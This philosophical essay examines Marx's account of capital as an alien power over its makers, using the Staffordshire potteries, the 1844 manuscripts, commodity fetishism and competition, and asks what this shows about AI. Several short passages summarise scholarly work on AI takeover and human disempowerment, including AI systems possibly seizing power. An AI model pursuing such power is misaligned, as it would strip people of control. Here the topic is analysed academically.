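# Capital as an alien power over its makers, and what it shows about AI

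## The question and the evidence that bears on it

Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and economist, argued that capital, which people make by working, comes to rule the people who make it. Later writers have applied this idea to artificial intelligence (AI). Some hold that capital or the market already is an early form of AI, while others treat capitalism as an earlier case of people losing control of something they had made. Whether either comparison is sound depends on who or what holds the power Marx described. It might belong to the people who own capital, to an arrangement that binds owners and workers alike, or to something that acts like an agent with a goal of its own.

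### The Staffordshire potteries

In 1863 twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the government for a law on child labor in their own trade. They claimed to be in roughly the position of a factory owner who would like to shorten the working day but whose rivals would then undersell him. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, about 11,000 children and young persons worked in the potteries, including 4,500 between eight and twelve years old. H. A. Bruce, who moved the bill that followed, told the House of Commons that children worked eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters and sometimes thirteen or fourteen under the worst. Many carried newly molded ware into stoves heated to 120 or 130 degrees.

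The employers admitted that this work stunted the children's growth and in many cases damaged their lungs and spines. They wrote that they deplored this harm, but that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent it because only some employers would consent.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx cites their petition to support a general claim. He argues that overwork does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because free competition confronts each of them with "external coercive laws." The petition supports him a little less directly than he suggests. The employers complained of colleagues who would not sign. Marx himself added the explanation that a partial agreement was useless because those colleagues would take the signatories' trade. His explanation is plausible, and he had a second case, in which cotton manufacturers in Blackburn did agree to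 run their mills for shorter hours for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. The wealthier firms used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

The adult potter was the person closest to a nine-year-old in a Staffordshire drying room who may have held power over him. Bruce told the House that workmen, who hired the boys themselves, generally treated them less humanely than the masters did, and that a great number of these workmen had petitioned against the bill. Many potters idled at the start of the week and made up the time later, which lengthened the boys' days too. The firm may also have held power over the boy, as may the competitors who put pressure on the firm. But some employers had little need of competition to make them want long hours.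 The factory inspectors whose reports Marx used had met a master who reckoned that ten extra minutes a day would earn him a thousand a year.

### Capital, wage labor and competition

The economists Marx was answering defined capital as a stock of raw materials, tools and provisions that were produced by past labor and are used in new production. Marx objected in lectures to German workers in Brussels in 1847, which he published in a newspaper two years later as *Wage Labour and Capital*. He wrote that a cotton-spinning machine is a machine for spinning cotton, and that it becomes capital only under certain conditions. Somebody must own it and use it to gain more money, and somebody else must work it for a wage because he has nothing to sell but his ability to work. Capital in this sense is money or goods used to gain more money by employing wage labor. It is a social relation as well as a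 stock of things, and the same machine would not be capital in a world without wage workers.

A commodity is a product that people exchange for other products, and its price is the amount of money it exchanges for. Under wage labor, people sell their capacity to work as a commodity too, for a day or a week at a time. In Marx's account, the worker receives the means to live, and the employer receives work that replaces what the worker consumes and adds further value, which Marx called surplus value.

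*Capital* illustrates this with a worker who needs six hours to produce the equivalent of a day's wage. In a twelve-hour day, the other six hours go to the employer, and the rate of surplus value, which is surplus hours divided by necessary hours, is 6/6, or 100 percent. In a nine-hour day it is 50 percent, and in a seven-hour day about 17 percent. The calculation depends on Marx's theory that labor time determines value, which most later economists have rejected. But even if the theory is wrong, employers have an interest in a long day because an idle mill costs its owner money. When Parliament debated a ten-hour limit for factories in the 1840s, opponents warned, as a supporter of the bill summarized their case in Hansard, that shorter hours would reduce output and, in the same proportion, the value of the fixed capital in the trade.

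Sellers compete in a market when they want the same buyers and each is free to cut his price. If one owner shortens his workers' hours and his rivals do not, he spreads the cost of his buildings and machines over fewer goods, and they can charge less. A law can remove this obstacle by binding all the owners, but only within its jurisdiction. According to Hansard, a speaker in the same ten-hours debates recalled the Home Secretary's fear that English cotton manufacturers would be unable to keep up with those on the Continent.

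### Power, and who can hold it

Philosophers distinguish power over someone from power to do something. One person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do what she would not otherwise do. Power to do something is the range of actions open to a person. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adds that power over others need not disempower them, and gives the example of a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for its benefit. The distinction helps explain the potteries. A master could have great power over the children in his works but little power to send them home after eight hours and stay in business.

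This leaves open whether the market had power over the master. Max Weber defines power as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance, and a market has no will. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) applies this definition to organizations that use AI. Susan Strange's idea of structural power seems more promising, since it covers the capacity to shape the frameworks within which other people act. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), which applies her idea to AI, still looks for the actors who control finance, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) describes social structures as networks of roles, incentives and norms that mostly grow up without a designer. He concedes that they can do things to people that we would call an exercise of power if we could trace them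 to somebody's decision. He still holds that structures give some people power over others, but only agents exercise it. Anyone who thinks a market can dominate people has to show that calling this domination is more than a choice of vocabulary.

Lazar also offers a rough test for whether something holds power itself or is only an instrument of someone else's. It very probably holds power over a person if it can affect her substantially, could have done otherwise, and nobody else effectively controls it. A program that applies preset rules fails the test, and the people who installed it hold the power. A system may pass if its behavior comes from its own learning and it runs at a speed and scale that its makers cannot effectively control. Lazar thinks that dialogue systems such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users, but he adds that this does not make them conscious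 or moral agents.

The test can be applied to the potteries. The master affects the child a great deal and takes orders from nobody, but the twenty-six firms disputed whether he could have done otherwise. Competition also affects the child, and no one effectively controls it, but it makes no choices, so it could not have done otherwise in the sense Lazar needs. By this test, it is neither an instrument nor a holder of power. Lazar's epigraph, a 1926 remark by the American philosopher John Dewey, comes close to describing this case. Dewey wrote that the instrument becomes a master and works as if it had a will of its own, "not because it has a will but because man has ..."

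An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over a series of steps. It chooses actions because they promote that goal and carries them out (by running programs or sending messages, for instance) without a person approving each one. AI alignment is the work of giving such systems goals that people want them to have, and of checking that training has produced those goals. Bales examines a worry that starts from the view that alignment involves unsolved technical problems. If it does, nobody can assume that a powerful system will have any regard for human welfare.

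Writers on AI disagree about which side of Lazar's line current systems fall on. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) count certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They present this as a claim about what the systems do and don't suggest that the systems are persons. *The Authority Resolution Framework* instead emphasizes that when an organization brings in AI agents, power moves to whoever designs and configures them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can change power relations among people without acting independently, including when it behaves just as its operators intend.

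### Three readings of capital's power

The owners' reading is that capital's power is the power of the people who own it. The masters ran the works and took the profits, and if all of them had wanted shorter hours, there would have been no hold-outs to fear. Marx often writes this way, as when he describes the fight over the working day as a struggle between the working class and "collective capital, i.e., the class of capitalists." If he is right, a change in who owns the potteries, or in what owners may do with them, should change how the children live.

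On the system reading, by contrast, the power belongs to an arrangement that constrains everyone in it, with no agent behind it. If so, a kinder owner who inherits the factory will keep the same working hours as the old one or lose the business. This reading comes from Marx's account of "external coercive laws." It allows that the owners can lose control without anybody else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this point in general terms, arguing that control is not always a fixed quantity that one party takes from another and that several parties can lose it together.

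Some of Marx's language also fits the agent reading, on which capital itself behaves as an agent with a goal. He writes that the capitalist is only "capital personified" and that capital has "one single life impulse," to create value and surplus value. This may only be vivid prose. To take it literally, we would want evidence of goal-directed behavior that the separate decisions of owners and managers do not already explain. Such evidence might show, for example, that when people block one way of making a profit, capital as a whole finds another.

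The readings can overlap. A class may dominate its workers while competition constrains each of its members, and Marx seems to have believed both. In *Wage Labour and Capital* he combines two of the readings in a single phrase, calling capital "an independent social power" and explaining that he means the power of a part of society.

They also correspond fairly well to three ways Bales says AI might disempower people. A group of humans might use AI systems to seize power over everyone else. The spread of AI into more settings might make the world too complex for people to understand or steer. Or AI systems might take power themselves, the possibility Bales goes on to study. He thinks it deserves serious thought but considers the case for its most extreme forms speculative.

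### How the comparison arose

Marx worked out his account of capital between the 1840s and the 1860s, with looms and steam engines in mind. In the 20th century, economists debating whether a socialist state could plan production came to describe the market as a kind of computer that takes in scattered information and produces prices. The British philosopher Nick Land combined these ideas in the 1990s by claiming that capitalism is artificial intelligence. In 2017 the science-fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross brought a more modest version to a wider public, in which corporations are a slow form of AI. These later writers were using capital to explain machines, the reverse of Marx's approach.

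### What each kind of evidence can show

Marx's writings are evidence of what he claimed, which his interpreters dispute. The writings cannot show that he was right, and even the facts he reports, such as the petition of the twenty-six firms, need checking against other records. Philosophical argument can establish what would have to be true for a market to count as holding power, or for "capital wants profit" to explain anything, before anyone looks for examples.

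A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. Suppose two potteries earn £100 a week each if both keep short hours, and £80 each if both keep long hours, because the extra ware lowers prices. If only one keeps long hours, it earns £130 and the other earns £40. Long hours then pay better whatever the other firm does (£130 against £100, or £80 against £40), so both firms keep them and earn £80 each when they could have earned £100. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It supports the system reading without assuming that either owner is malicious, and it explains why employers might ask Parliament to restrain them. But the figures are invented, and the result depends on their order. If both firms earned £120 when both kept long hours, both owners would be better off than with short hours and there would be no dilemma. The model cannot show which set of figures describes Staffordshire.

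Establishing who gives the orders, who sets the pace and who keeps the proceeds requires observing workplaces, as Victorian inspectors did and sociologists do today. Such observation revealed the workmen who hired the boys, whom a theory with only capitalists and laborers would have missed. It is less useful for explaining why the same hours prevail across a whole industry, because the firms that tried different hours and failed are no longer there to observe.

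The historical record also bears on whether people who had lost control of something like the working day ever got it back, though passing a law did not always restore control. By Marx's account, Parliament passed five labor laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and children went on working through the night. A historian who relied on the statutes alone would date the recovery of control about thirty years too early.

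## Marx's 1844 argument that the worker's product becomes an alien power

In 1844, while living in Paris, Marx filled notebooks with extracts from Adam Smith and other economists and his own comments on them. Editors later published what survives as *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. The part they titled "Estranged Labour" contains his first sustained argument that workers fall under the power of what they make. He uses two German words interchangeably for this condition, translated as "estrangement" and "alienation." The text is a rough draft that stops in the middle of an argument, and Marx never published it.

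### From an economic fact to a hostile power

Marx complains that economists start from private property without explaining it, much as a theologian explains evil by the fall of man. He proposes to start instead from "an actual economic fact," that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. This is doubtful as a claim about wages, and Marx had reason to know it, since earlier in the same notebook he had copied out Smith's view that the growth of capital raises wages. His argument also has to hold even if wages rise, because he later dismisses an enforced wage increase as "better payment for the slave." It needs to rest on the fact that workers' output accumulates as other people's capital, so that the more they produce, the larger the capital they face. That could be true while their wages rise.

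Marx then distinguishes objectification from estrangement, which occur together in wage labor. A carpenter who builds a table for his own kitchen has put his labor into an object that now exists apart from him. Marx calls this objectification and does not object to it. Estrangement occurs when the maker loses the object and it confronts him as a hostile power. According to *Alienation Redux* (Musto, 2021), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had treated alienation as inherent in labor, whereas Marx confined it to one kind of economy, which people could replace.

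Objectification, the making of a product, is hard to separate from estrangement, and the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács later admitted that he had equated them. Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher, argued in 1933 that anyone who works must conform to the thing he works on, even when he is carrying out his own plans. A carpenter does have to follow the grain of the wood, but that doesn't mean he can be fired or will go hungry if he stops. Marx's distinction holds if estrangement means dependence on something outside the task, and not just the resistance of the material.

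Marx then compares work with religion. The German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach had argued in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841) that God is an imaginary being onto whom people project their own nature. Marx follows him: "The more man puts into God, the less he retains in himself." The comparison suggests how something people have made could rule them without being alive, but it has two weaknesses. Feuerbach's God has no hold on a person who stops believing in him, whereas a mill owner can lock a weaver out whatever the weaver believes. The comparison also assumes that workers lose whatever powers they put into the product, though people often grow more skilled by working. Marx claims that under wage labor ingenious work makes workers less ingenious, but he would need evidence from workshops to show it.

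### Four kinds of alienation in one working day

A woman in an 1840s cotton mill might tend power looms for twelve hours a day. The calico she weaves belongs to the mill's owner, who sells it and spends part of the money on more looms. This is alienation from the product in Marx's strong sense, because the sale of her cloth has helped pay for the machines at which she must ask for work the next day.

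She is also alienated from her own activity. An overseer decides when the looms start and how fast they run, and she weaves only because she needs the wage. Marx writes that the worker "feels at home when he is not working." In a passage that Musto quotes, he made the same point to his Brussels audience without the philosophical vocabulary, saying that the worker's life begins after the twelve hours of work, at the table, in the tavern or in bed.

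Alienation from "species-being" is harder to see in the mill. Marx takes the term from Feuerbach and uses it for what makes people human, which he thinks is free, conscious activity. Bees and beavers build what they or their young immediately need, while people can choose and plan what they make, and they make beautiful things even when no need is pressing. The weaver may have a pattern in her head, but the mill owner wants plain calico. She uses her ability to plan and judge to buy bread, so the ability that sets her apart from a beaver serves the needs she shares with it.

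Finally, the worker is alienated from other people. The woman waiting at the gate wants her job and sees her as a rival, while the owner sees her as a cost. Marx derives this from the loss of species-being, arguing that people estranged from their common nature are also estranged from one another. A reader who doubts that humans share such a nature can still accept that the two women are rivals.

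### To whom the power belongs

If the product confronts the worker as an alien power, Marx asks, "to whom, then, does it belong?" He rules out the gods. People in Egypt, India and Mexico appeared to build temples for them, but he says the gods were never the lords of labor on their own. He also rules out nature, since it would be absurd for people to surrender their products to nature while subduing it through industry. He concludes that "only man himself can be this alien power over man." This man is the capitalist, "or whatever one chooses to call the master of labor." Even religious estrangement, he adds, takes the form of a relation between layman and priest.

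This is the owners' reading, and it agrees with Lazar's view that only agents exercise power. Elsewhere in the notebooks, Marx says owners prevail over workers because the capitalist can live longer without the worker than the worker can without him. But his argument by elimination proves less than it seems to. The calico has a legal owner, so if the weaver does not own it, somebody else does, but power need not have an owner in that way. The argument does not rule out the market, or any other arrangement among people, because Marx leaves these off his list of candidates.

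On other pages, Marx does consider a power that rules the capitalist too. In his notes on profit, he writes that the capitalist has power only as an owner of capital, whatever his personal qualities, and promises to show later "the governing power of capital over the capitalist himself." The sentence that conflicts most directly with "Estranged Labour" is in the third notebook. In Martin Milligan's translation, it says that "all is under (the sway) of inhuman power" and that this "applies also to the capitalist." Another English version has "an inhuman power rules over everything," and this "goes for the capitalists too." But "inhuman" might mean only cruel, so the sentence alone does not prove that Marx meant a power that no human being holds.

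The pages around it are more helpful, because Marx contrasts a rich man who spends lavishly and regards wealth as his own power with a sober industrialist who counts his pleasures as an expense that his capital must recoup. As industry develops, the rate of interest falls and the spendthrift's income shrinks. He can spend his capital until he is ruined, or he can become an industrialist. He faces this choice even though he owns a great deal and nobody orders him to make it. This shows how an arrangement could constrain an owner, as the system reading requires.

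Marx went further in *The German Ideology*, which he wrote with Friedrich Engels in 1845 and 1846. They argue that "man's own deed becomes an alien power opposed to him" because nobody chose how labor is divided. A hunter, a fisherman and a herdsman must each keep to one occupation or lose his living. Their combined work has results that none of them intended, and they experience it as an outside force whose origin they do not know. Trade, for example, is only the exchange of people's products, yet it "rules the whole world" through supply and demand. Marx and Engels conclude that the alien power is the world market.

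In this passage, the alien power is people's own joint power, which they cannot steer because they never agreed to combine it. The passage mentions no master and does not support reading the power as an agent. Marx and Engels mock the idea that the pressure is a trick played by a universal spirit. They also call it fantastic to treat a series of connected individuals as one individual that generates itself. Marcuse (1932), writing about the 1844 notebooks as soon as they appeared, described a world of money and commodities that confronts people as a hostile power. His description is closer to *The German Ideology* than to the master of labor in "Estranged Labour."

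### Human nature, control and ownership

Part of Marx's 1844 argument depends on a theory of human nature. If free, conscious activity is not what makes people human, the weaver has not lost her humanity by weaving plain calico, although she may have lost something she would have enjoyed. The theory also lets Marx call a worker alienated even if she likes her job and wants no other. American sociologists avoided this difficulty by redefining alienation. According to Musto, Melvin Seeman (1959) divided it into five conditions, including powerlessness and isolation, and Robert Blauner (1964) defined it as a quality of personal experience. A survey can detect alienation in that sense, but it would miss a contented worker whose livelihood depends entirely on someone else's decisions. *The German Ideology* offers a way around both problems. In it, Marx and Engels describe a power that grows out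 of people's control and thwarts their expectations. To apply that description, we need to know what people were trying to do and whether they could do it, but we don't need a theory of species-being.

Losing ownership is different from losing control. A baker who sells a loaf no longer owns it, but the loaf has no power over her. The weaver, however, depends on what the money from her cloth has bought. Marx says that the worker becomes a servant of his object in that he receives from it both his work and his means of subsistence. Someone who can withhold both has considerable control over her. Marx's argument therefore shows that she is controlled only if it includes her dependence as a premise, in addition to her loss of ownership. It does not show that she once had control and then lost it. Marx refuses to begin from what he calls a "fictitious primordial condition," and he measures the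 loss against what work could be.

Suppose that fifty weavers buy their mill. They make 500 pieces of cloth a week, sell them at 4 shillings each and spend 2 shillings a piece on yarn and upkeep, which leaves 20 shillings for each weaver. Rival mills then bring the price down to 3 shillings and sixpence, and each weaver's share falls to 15 shillings. To earn 20 again at the same pace of work, they would have to weave about 667 pieces a week and work twelve hours a day instead of nine. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how workers who own their mill may still face the choice that the Staffordshire masters complained of. The weavers have gained something, since they make the choice themselves and no master profits from it. Their estrangement has ended if the alien power can only be another person, but much of it remains if that power is the market.

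Marx was already inclined to the second answer in 1844. He objected to the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that equal wages would only put everyone in the worker's present relation to his labor, with society as "an abstract capitalist." In *The German Ideology*, he and Engels predict that the power of supply and demand will dissolve once people abolish private property and regulate production in common. The Soviet bloc casts some doubt on that prediction. Musto reports that the Polish philosopher Adam Schaff argued that ending private ownership there did not automatically end alienation, because work was still a commodity. A defender of Marx can fairly reply that Soviet workers did not control the plan, but this implies that changing the legal owner is not enough.

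### Whether Marx kept the theory

Few people could read any of this before 1932. According to the editors at Progress Publishers, the Institute of Marxism-Leninism in Moscow first published the 1844 notebooks in German that year; Milligan's English translation followed in 1959. *The German Ideology* also first appeared in full in 1932. By then Marxism had been a political movement for decades, and Musto finds alienation entirely absent from the Marxism of the Second International, the federation of socialist parties that lasted from 1889 to 1914.

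The French philosopher Louis Althusser argued in the 1960s that a break separated the young Marx from the author of *Capital*, and he considered the 1844 notebooks the furthest of Marx's texts from Marxism. He said openly that the dispute was political. Others treated the notebooks as Marx's best work and *Capital* as a retreat from it. The Communist authorities also preferred the later Marx, and the institute responsible for Marx's works in East Berlin put the notebooks in a supplementary volume with a smaller print run. The German scholar Iring Fetscher thought that a Soviet reader would have taken the early writings as criticism of life under Stalin.

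Musto rejects both extremes. He calls the 1844 text a first approximation, written when Marx had barely begun to study economics, but holds that Marx never lost interest in alienation. His best evidence comes from manuscripts Marx wrote in middle age. In the *Grundrisse*, the economic notebooks of 1857–58, Marx describes the conditions of labor as the wealth of an "alien subject" that stands over the worker. In a draft for *Capital* from 1863–64, he writes that the capitalist's rule over the worker "is the rule of things over man." In *Capital* itself, Marx takes up the theme under the name commodity fetishism.

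These passages make it hard to believe that Marx dropped the idea of a product that rules its producer, but they don't show that he kept the theory of species-being, which none of them mentions. Althusser may therefore be right that Marx abandoned his early theory of human nature, even if Musto is right that he kept the idea of an alien power. In 1844 Marx thought that people held this power, but he later changed his mind, or at least became less certain. He writes in the *Grundrisse* of the social power that money carries: "rob the thing of this social power and you must give it to persons."

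Marx had also thought he could discover causes by examining a concept. In "Estranged Labour" he writes that private property looks like the cause of alienated labor but "results by analysis" as its consequence. Analysis can show that the two require each other, but not which came first. A weaver cannot work for a master unless there is one, and no one is a master unless someone works for him, but this does not explain why weavers went to work in other people's mills. Marx himself asks how people came to estrange their labor and remarks that this way of putting the question already contains the answer, but the notebook breaks off before he gives it. Within two years he and Engels wrote that general abstractions, viewed apart from real history, "have in themselves no value whatsoever."

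## Marx's Capital on fetishism, self-expanding value and competition

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx again compared the power of products with the power of gods, but he now had an answer to the objection that a god rules only believers. He used the term "commodity fetishism" for the way relations between people appear, and operate, as relations between things with prices. They operate that way whatever anyone believes, since a buyer who understands that a price reflects relations between people still has to pay it.

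### What a bootmaker learns from a price

A bootmaker who works alone might need twenty hours to make a pair of boots. He does not know what other bootmakers are doing, and nobody tells him how many boots the town wants. He goes to market expecting 15 shillings and finds similar pairs selling for 8, because a workshop elsewhere makes them in half the time. He learns what his work is worth to other people only when he tries to sell the boots. He must then work faster, find cheaper leather or take up another trade. Marx argues that this is the normal condition of people who produce independently of one another. He writes that the social character of their work "does not show itself except in the act of exchange."

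Price is not a physical property of boots, as weight is. Marx jokes that no chemist has ever discovered exchange value in a pearl or a diamond. But the bootmaker is right to think that his living depends on a price he cannot set. Marx therefore says that relations between producers appear to them "as what they really are, material relations between persons and social relations between things." The values of their products change "independently of the will, foresight and action of the producers," and these objects "rule the producers instead of being ruled by them."

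Understanding this doesn't free anyone. A bootmaker who has read *Capital* still gets 8 shillings. Marx points out that the air likewise stayed the same after chemists discovered which gases it contains.

English readers can easily take fetishism for a mere illusion. In *On the Need for a New English Translation of Marx's Capital*, the German philosopher Wolfgang Fritz Haug partly blames Ben Fowkes's 1976 translation. He objects that Fowkes translates *dinglich*, "thing-like," as "material." He also objects that Fowkes adds "on the surface" to a sentence about use value and value, which makes reality look like a covering over a hidden essence. In Haug's view, the relations between sellers take place in plain sight, in what people do when they offer one thing for another.

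Marx uses other cases to show that this dependence is a feature of markets, not of work in general. Robinson Crusoe divides his time among his tasks and keeps accounts, but he has no prices to deal with. A medieval serf is under his lord's power, but he knows that the days he works for the lord are a definite quantity of his own labor. In a later footnote, Marx draws the same contrast with two French proverbs: "No land without its lord" and "Money has no master."

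The passage on fetishism supports the system reading. The bootmaker has no employer, and none of his rivals has singled him out. Marx has not yet brought in capitalists, so the power he describes would remain if every producer owned his own tools. The passage gives little support to the agent reading, because the "action" of the boots is only the combined action of the people who make, sell and buy them. When Marx writes of a table that evolves ideas out of its "wooden brain," he is making fun of how commodities appear to people.

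Marxists and their critics disagree about how much the fetishism argument explains. The Soviet economist Isaak Rubin treated it as a general theory of economic relations among commodity producers. He quoted an opponent, Rykachev, who had found in it only "superficial, empty and essentially inaccurate analogies." Pilling (1980), in *Marx's 'Capital', Philosophy and Political Economy*, sided with Rubin, though he noted that Marx gave fetishism its own section only after the first edition. Rykachev has a point about the analogies, but the bootmaker's case depends on neither them nor Marx's labor theory of value, because one bootmaker does not determine the price of boots under any theory of price.

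### Selling in order to buy, and buying in order to sell

The bootmaker sells boots because he wants bread, so he has a reason to stop once he has eaten. Marx writes this circuit as C–M–C, in which a commodity is exchanged for money and the money for another commodity. In his example, a peasant sells a quarter of corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. The peasant may return with more corn next year, but he sells it to get clothes, and his need for them limits the exchange.

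A merchant who buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110 follows a different circuit, M–C–M′. M′ is the original sum plus surplus value, here £10. If the merchant expected only his £100 back, he would do better to avoid the risk and keep it at home, as a miser does.

This second circuit has no internal stopping point because it begins and ends with money. Clothes and corn have different uses, but £110 differs from £100 only in amount. The merchant's reason for turning £100 into £110 is also a reason to turn £110 into £121. Marx concludes that "the circulation of capital has therefore no limits." He credits Aristotle with a similar distinction between managing a household, which has a natural limit, and making money, which seems to have none.

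But Marx's argument applies only if "the expansion of value is once aimed at," and a merchant may aim at something else. He can sell his cotton, spend the £110 on his daughter's wedding and never trade again. Marx allows for this, since money that someone spends or locks in a chest is no longer capital. He has shown that no sum is enough for someone who pursues money for its own sake, but not that anybody must pursue it that way.

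Marx's description of the capitalist has the same form. The owner of money functions as a capitalist "only in so far as" his sole motive is to gain ever more wealth in the abstract. To that extent he is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will." A mill owner who would rather hunt three days a week is not a counterexample, because Marx's definition makes him less of a capitalist. The passage is therefore not evidence of how many owners behave this way.

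The consciousness and will of "capital personified" are the capitalist's, so the phrase supports the agent reading less than it seems to. Capital has a goal here because a person has adopted one. If he adopted it freely, that fits the owners' reading. The system reading holds only if something makes him adopt it.

### Where the ten pounds come from

The cotton merchant might gain £10 by dealing with someone who does not know the price in the next town, but that would only transfer £10 between them without adding to the total. Marx looks for a source of gain that would exist even if everything sold at full value, and he argues that it must lie in the commodity the capitalist buys. He finds it in labor power, the worker's capacity to work. *Capital Volume II* accordingly writes the circuit as M–C ... P ... C′–M′, where P is production and C′ is the resulting commodity, worth more than those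 that went in.

A twelve-hour day in which six hours cover the wage can produce Marx's £10 gain. Suppose a mill owner spends £90 on cotton and spindle wear, and £10 on forty days' work at 5 shillings a day. Marx holds that the cotton and spindles pass their own value on to the yarn but add no new value. Each spinner adds 5 shillings of value in her first six hours, which covers her wage, and another 5 in the next six. Forty such days add £20, so the yarn sells for £110. If the spinners went home after six hours for the same wage, they would use half as much cotton, and the owner would spend £55 and get £55 back.

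An economist who rejects the labor theory of value could still accept the circuit and explain the £10 as a reward for risk or for waiting. Marx's explanation matters for the three readings because it denies that money grows by its own power. In his account, the £10 comes from people who own no mill and goes to someone who does, which supports the owners' reading.

### The automatic subject

Before he gives that explanation, Marx describes value as if it grew by its own power. In the circuit M–C–M′, he says, value passes from money into goods and back without getting lost, and so "verwandelt sich ... in ein automatisches Subjekt" (literally, "turns into an automatic subject"). He then calls it the subject of a process, and next the *übergreifendes Subjekt*, a subject that extends over the whole process and dominates it.

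Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling's 1887 English translation left out the noun "subject." In it, value "assumes an automatically active character" and is "the active factor in a process." Fowkes restored "automatic subject," and many English-speaking Marxists adopted the phrase from him. Princeton University Press published a new translation by Paul Reitter in 2024, and Endter and Knatz (2024) interviewed him about it. Reitter worked from a single text, the second German edition of 1872. In a review that Portside circulated, Meade McCloughan praises this choice because readers can easily compare the English with what Marx wrote, whereas Fowkes had combined two later German editions with the French one.

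The German is unclear too. A 1928 Berlin edition of the first volume, *Der Produktionsprozeß des Kapitals*, explains hard words in brackets. It glosses "automatisches Subjekt" as a being with its own motion, but two sentences later it glosses "Subjekt" as *Träger*, or bearer. A being with its own motion might be an animal, whereas a bearer of changes need not do anything. A river, for example, stays the same river while its water rises. Value is a subject in this weaker sense if it is simply what the merchant tracks in his books while his cash becomes cotton and his cotton becomes cash.

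Hans-Georg Bensch thinks Marx meant something stronger. In *Zum "Automatischen Subjekt"*, he denies that the word "subject" is an accident, a metaphor or irony. He takes it to echo Hegel's claim that the true must be understood not only as substance but equally as subject, and adds that for Marx, what Hegel considered the truth is "in truth" the false. According to Micaloni's *Automatic subject* (2024), critical writers now widely assume that capital resembles a subject. The historian Moishe Postone went further and, according to an editorial note to Bonefeld's *Capital as subject and the existence of labor* (1995), gave capital the place in history that Lukács had given to the working class.

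Some of Marx's wording suggests that he is asserting that capital is a subject rather than describing how it appears. He writes that value "in truth" becomes the subject of the process. He returns to the point in the second volume, in a passage that an East German dictionary, the *Wörterbuch des wissenschaftlichen Kommunismus* (1986), quotes in part, saying that self-expanding value includes class relations and can be understood only as a movement, not as a thing at rest. He then criticizes those who regard the independence of value as a mere abstraction, arguing that industrial capital carries out this abstraction in practice.

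Other wording suggests that value only appears to expand itself. Marx writes that value suddenly "stellt sich ... dar," or presents itself, as a substance that moves itself. He ends by calling M–C–M′ the formula of capital as it "erscheint," or appears, directly in circulation, a phrase Moore and Aveling translate using "prima facie." He also says that value has acquired an "occult quality" and lays golden eggs, claims he can hardly expect readers to believe. The arrangement of the book supports the same reading, because Marx presents money that breeds money and explains it by the purchase of labor power within a single chapter. *Notes on CAPITAL* points out that the usual English editions divide this German chapter into chapters four, five and six.

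Marx seems to be reporting the idea that value expands by itself without believing it, because he goes on to say who expands it. But he does believe that money circulates in a process whose participants need it to come back as a larger sum, and he doesn't think they designed that process. Werner Bonefeld takes a similar view in *Critical Theory and the Critique of Political Economy*, where he writes that social relations appear as self-moving economic things, and that the economic world nevertheless "is and remains a world of definite social relations." *There is a tendency to fetishize the fetish*, a 2015 Viewpoint Magazine interview with Karl Reitter (not the translator), emphasizes his view that *Capital* is mainly about those relations and the struggles within them, not about an autonomous subject.

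The chapter as a whole fits the system reading better than the agent reading, although its sentence about the automatic subject, read alone, is the best evidence in *Capital* for the agent reading. In the chapter, the merchant, never value, chooses between cotton and wool or holds back when the price is too high. Value would therefore fail Lazar's test for holding power, which requires that the holder could have done otherwise.

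### Two mills and a cheaper loom

A merchant can still retire, but Marx argues in his chapter on accumulation that the "external coercive laws" of competition force capitalists who stay in business to keep expanding their capital merely to preserve it.

Suppose two mills each weave 1,000 pieces of cloth a week at a cost of 9 shillings a piece and sell them for 10. Each owner makes £50 profit a week. The first owner then installs looms that lower his cost to 7 shillings and raise his output to 1,500 pieces. He cuts his price to 9 shillings to sell the extra cloth, and his profit rises to £150.

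The second owner will lose his customers if he keeps his price at 10 shillings, and will cover his costs but make no profit if he matches the new price. Wages account for 3 of his 9 shillings in costs, so he could restore his old margin by cutting them by a third, if his weavers accepted it. He could also try to make them work longer for the same pay, or sell the mill.

Or he could borrow money and buy the new looms. The two mills would then produce 3,000 pieces a week instead of 2,000, and the price would fall further, say to 7 shillings and 8 pence. At that price each owner makes 8 pence a piece on 1,500 pieces, which is £50 again. Each has the same profit as before but more money tied up in looms, while their customers pay almost a quarter less. Neither can go back to the old looms, which used to earn £50 a week and would now lose about £67.

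| | First mill: cost, output and weekly profit | Second mill: cost, output and weekly profit | Price per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use old looms | 9s, 1,000 pieces, £50 | 9s, 1,000 pieces, £50 | 10s |
| Only the first has new looms | 7s, 1,500 pieces, £150 | 9s, 1,000 pieces, £0 | 9s |
| Both have new looms | 7s, 1,500 pieces, £50 | 7s, 1,500 pieces, £50 | 7s 8d |

The figures are invented to illustrate a sequence Marx describes. In his account, the first firm to use a better method earns an extra gain as long as it can sell above its own cost and below its rivals' price. Once the rivals have copied the method, the gain disappears and firms start looking for the next improvement. Jon Elster, a later critic, would object to any explanation that appealed to capital's needs without giving a mechanism of this kind.

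This is the strongest support in *Capital* for the system reading, because it holds whether the second owner is greedy or generous. But he still has power. Two of his choices shift the loss onto his weavers, and he can consider those choices only because he employs people who need the work. Competition explains why he has to find a saving, and his power as an owner helps explain why he may take it from their wages.

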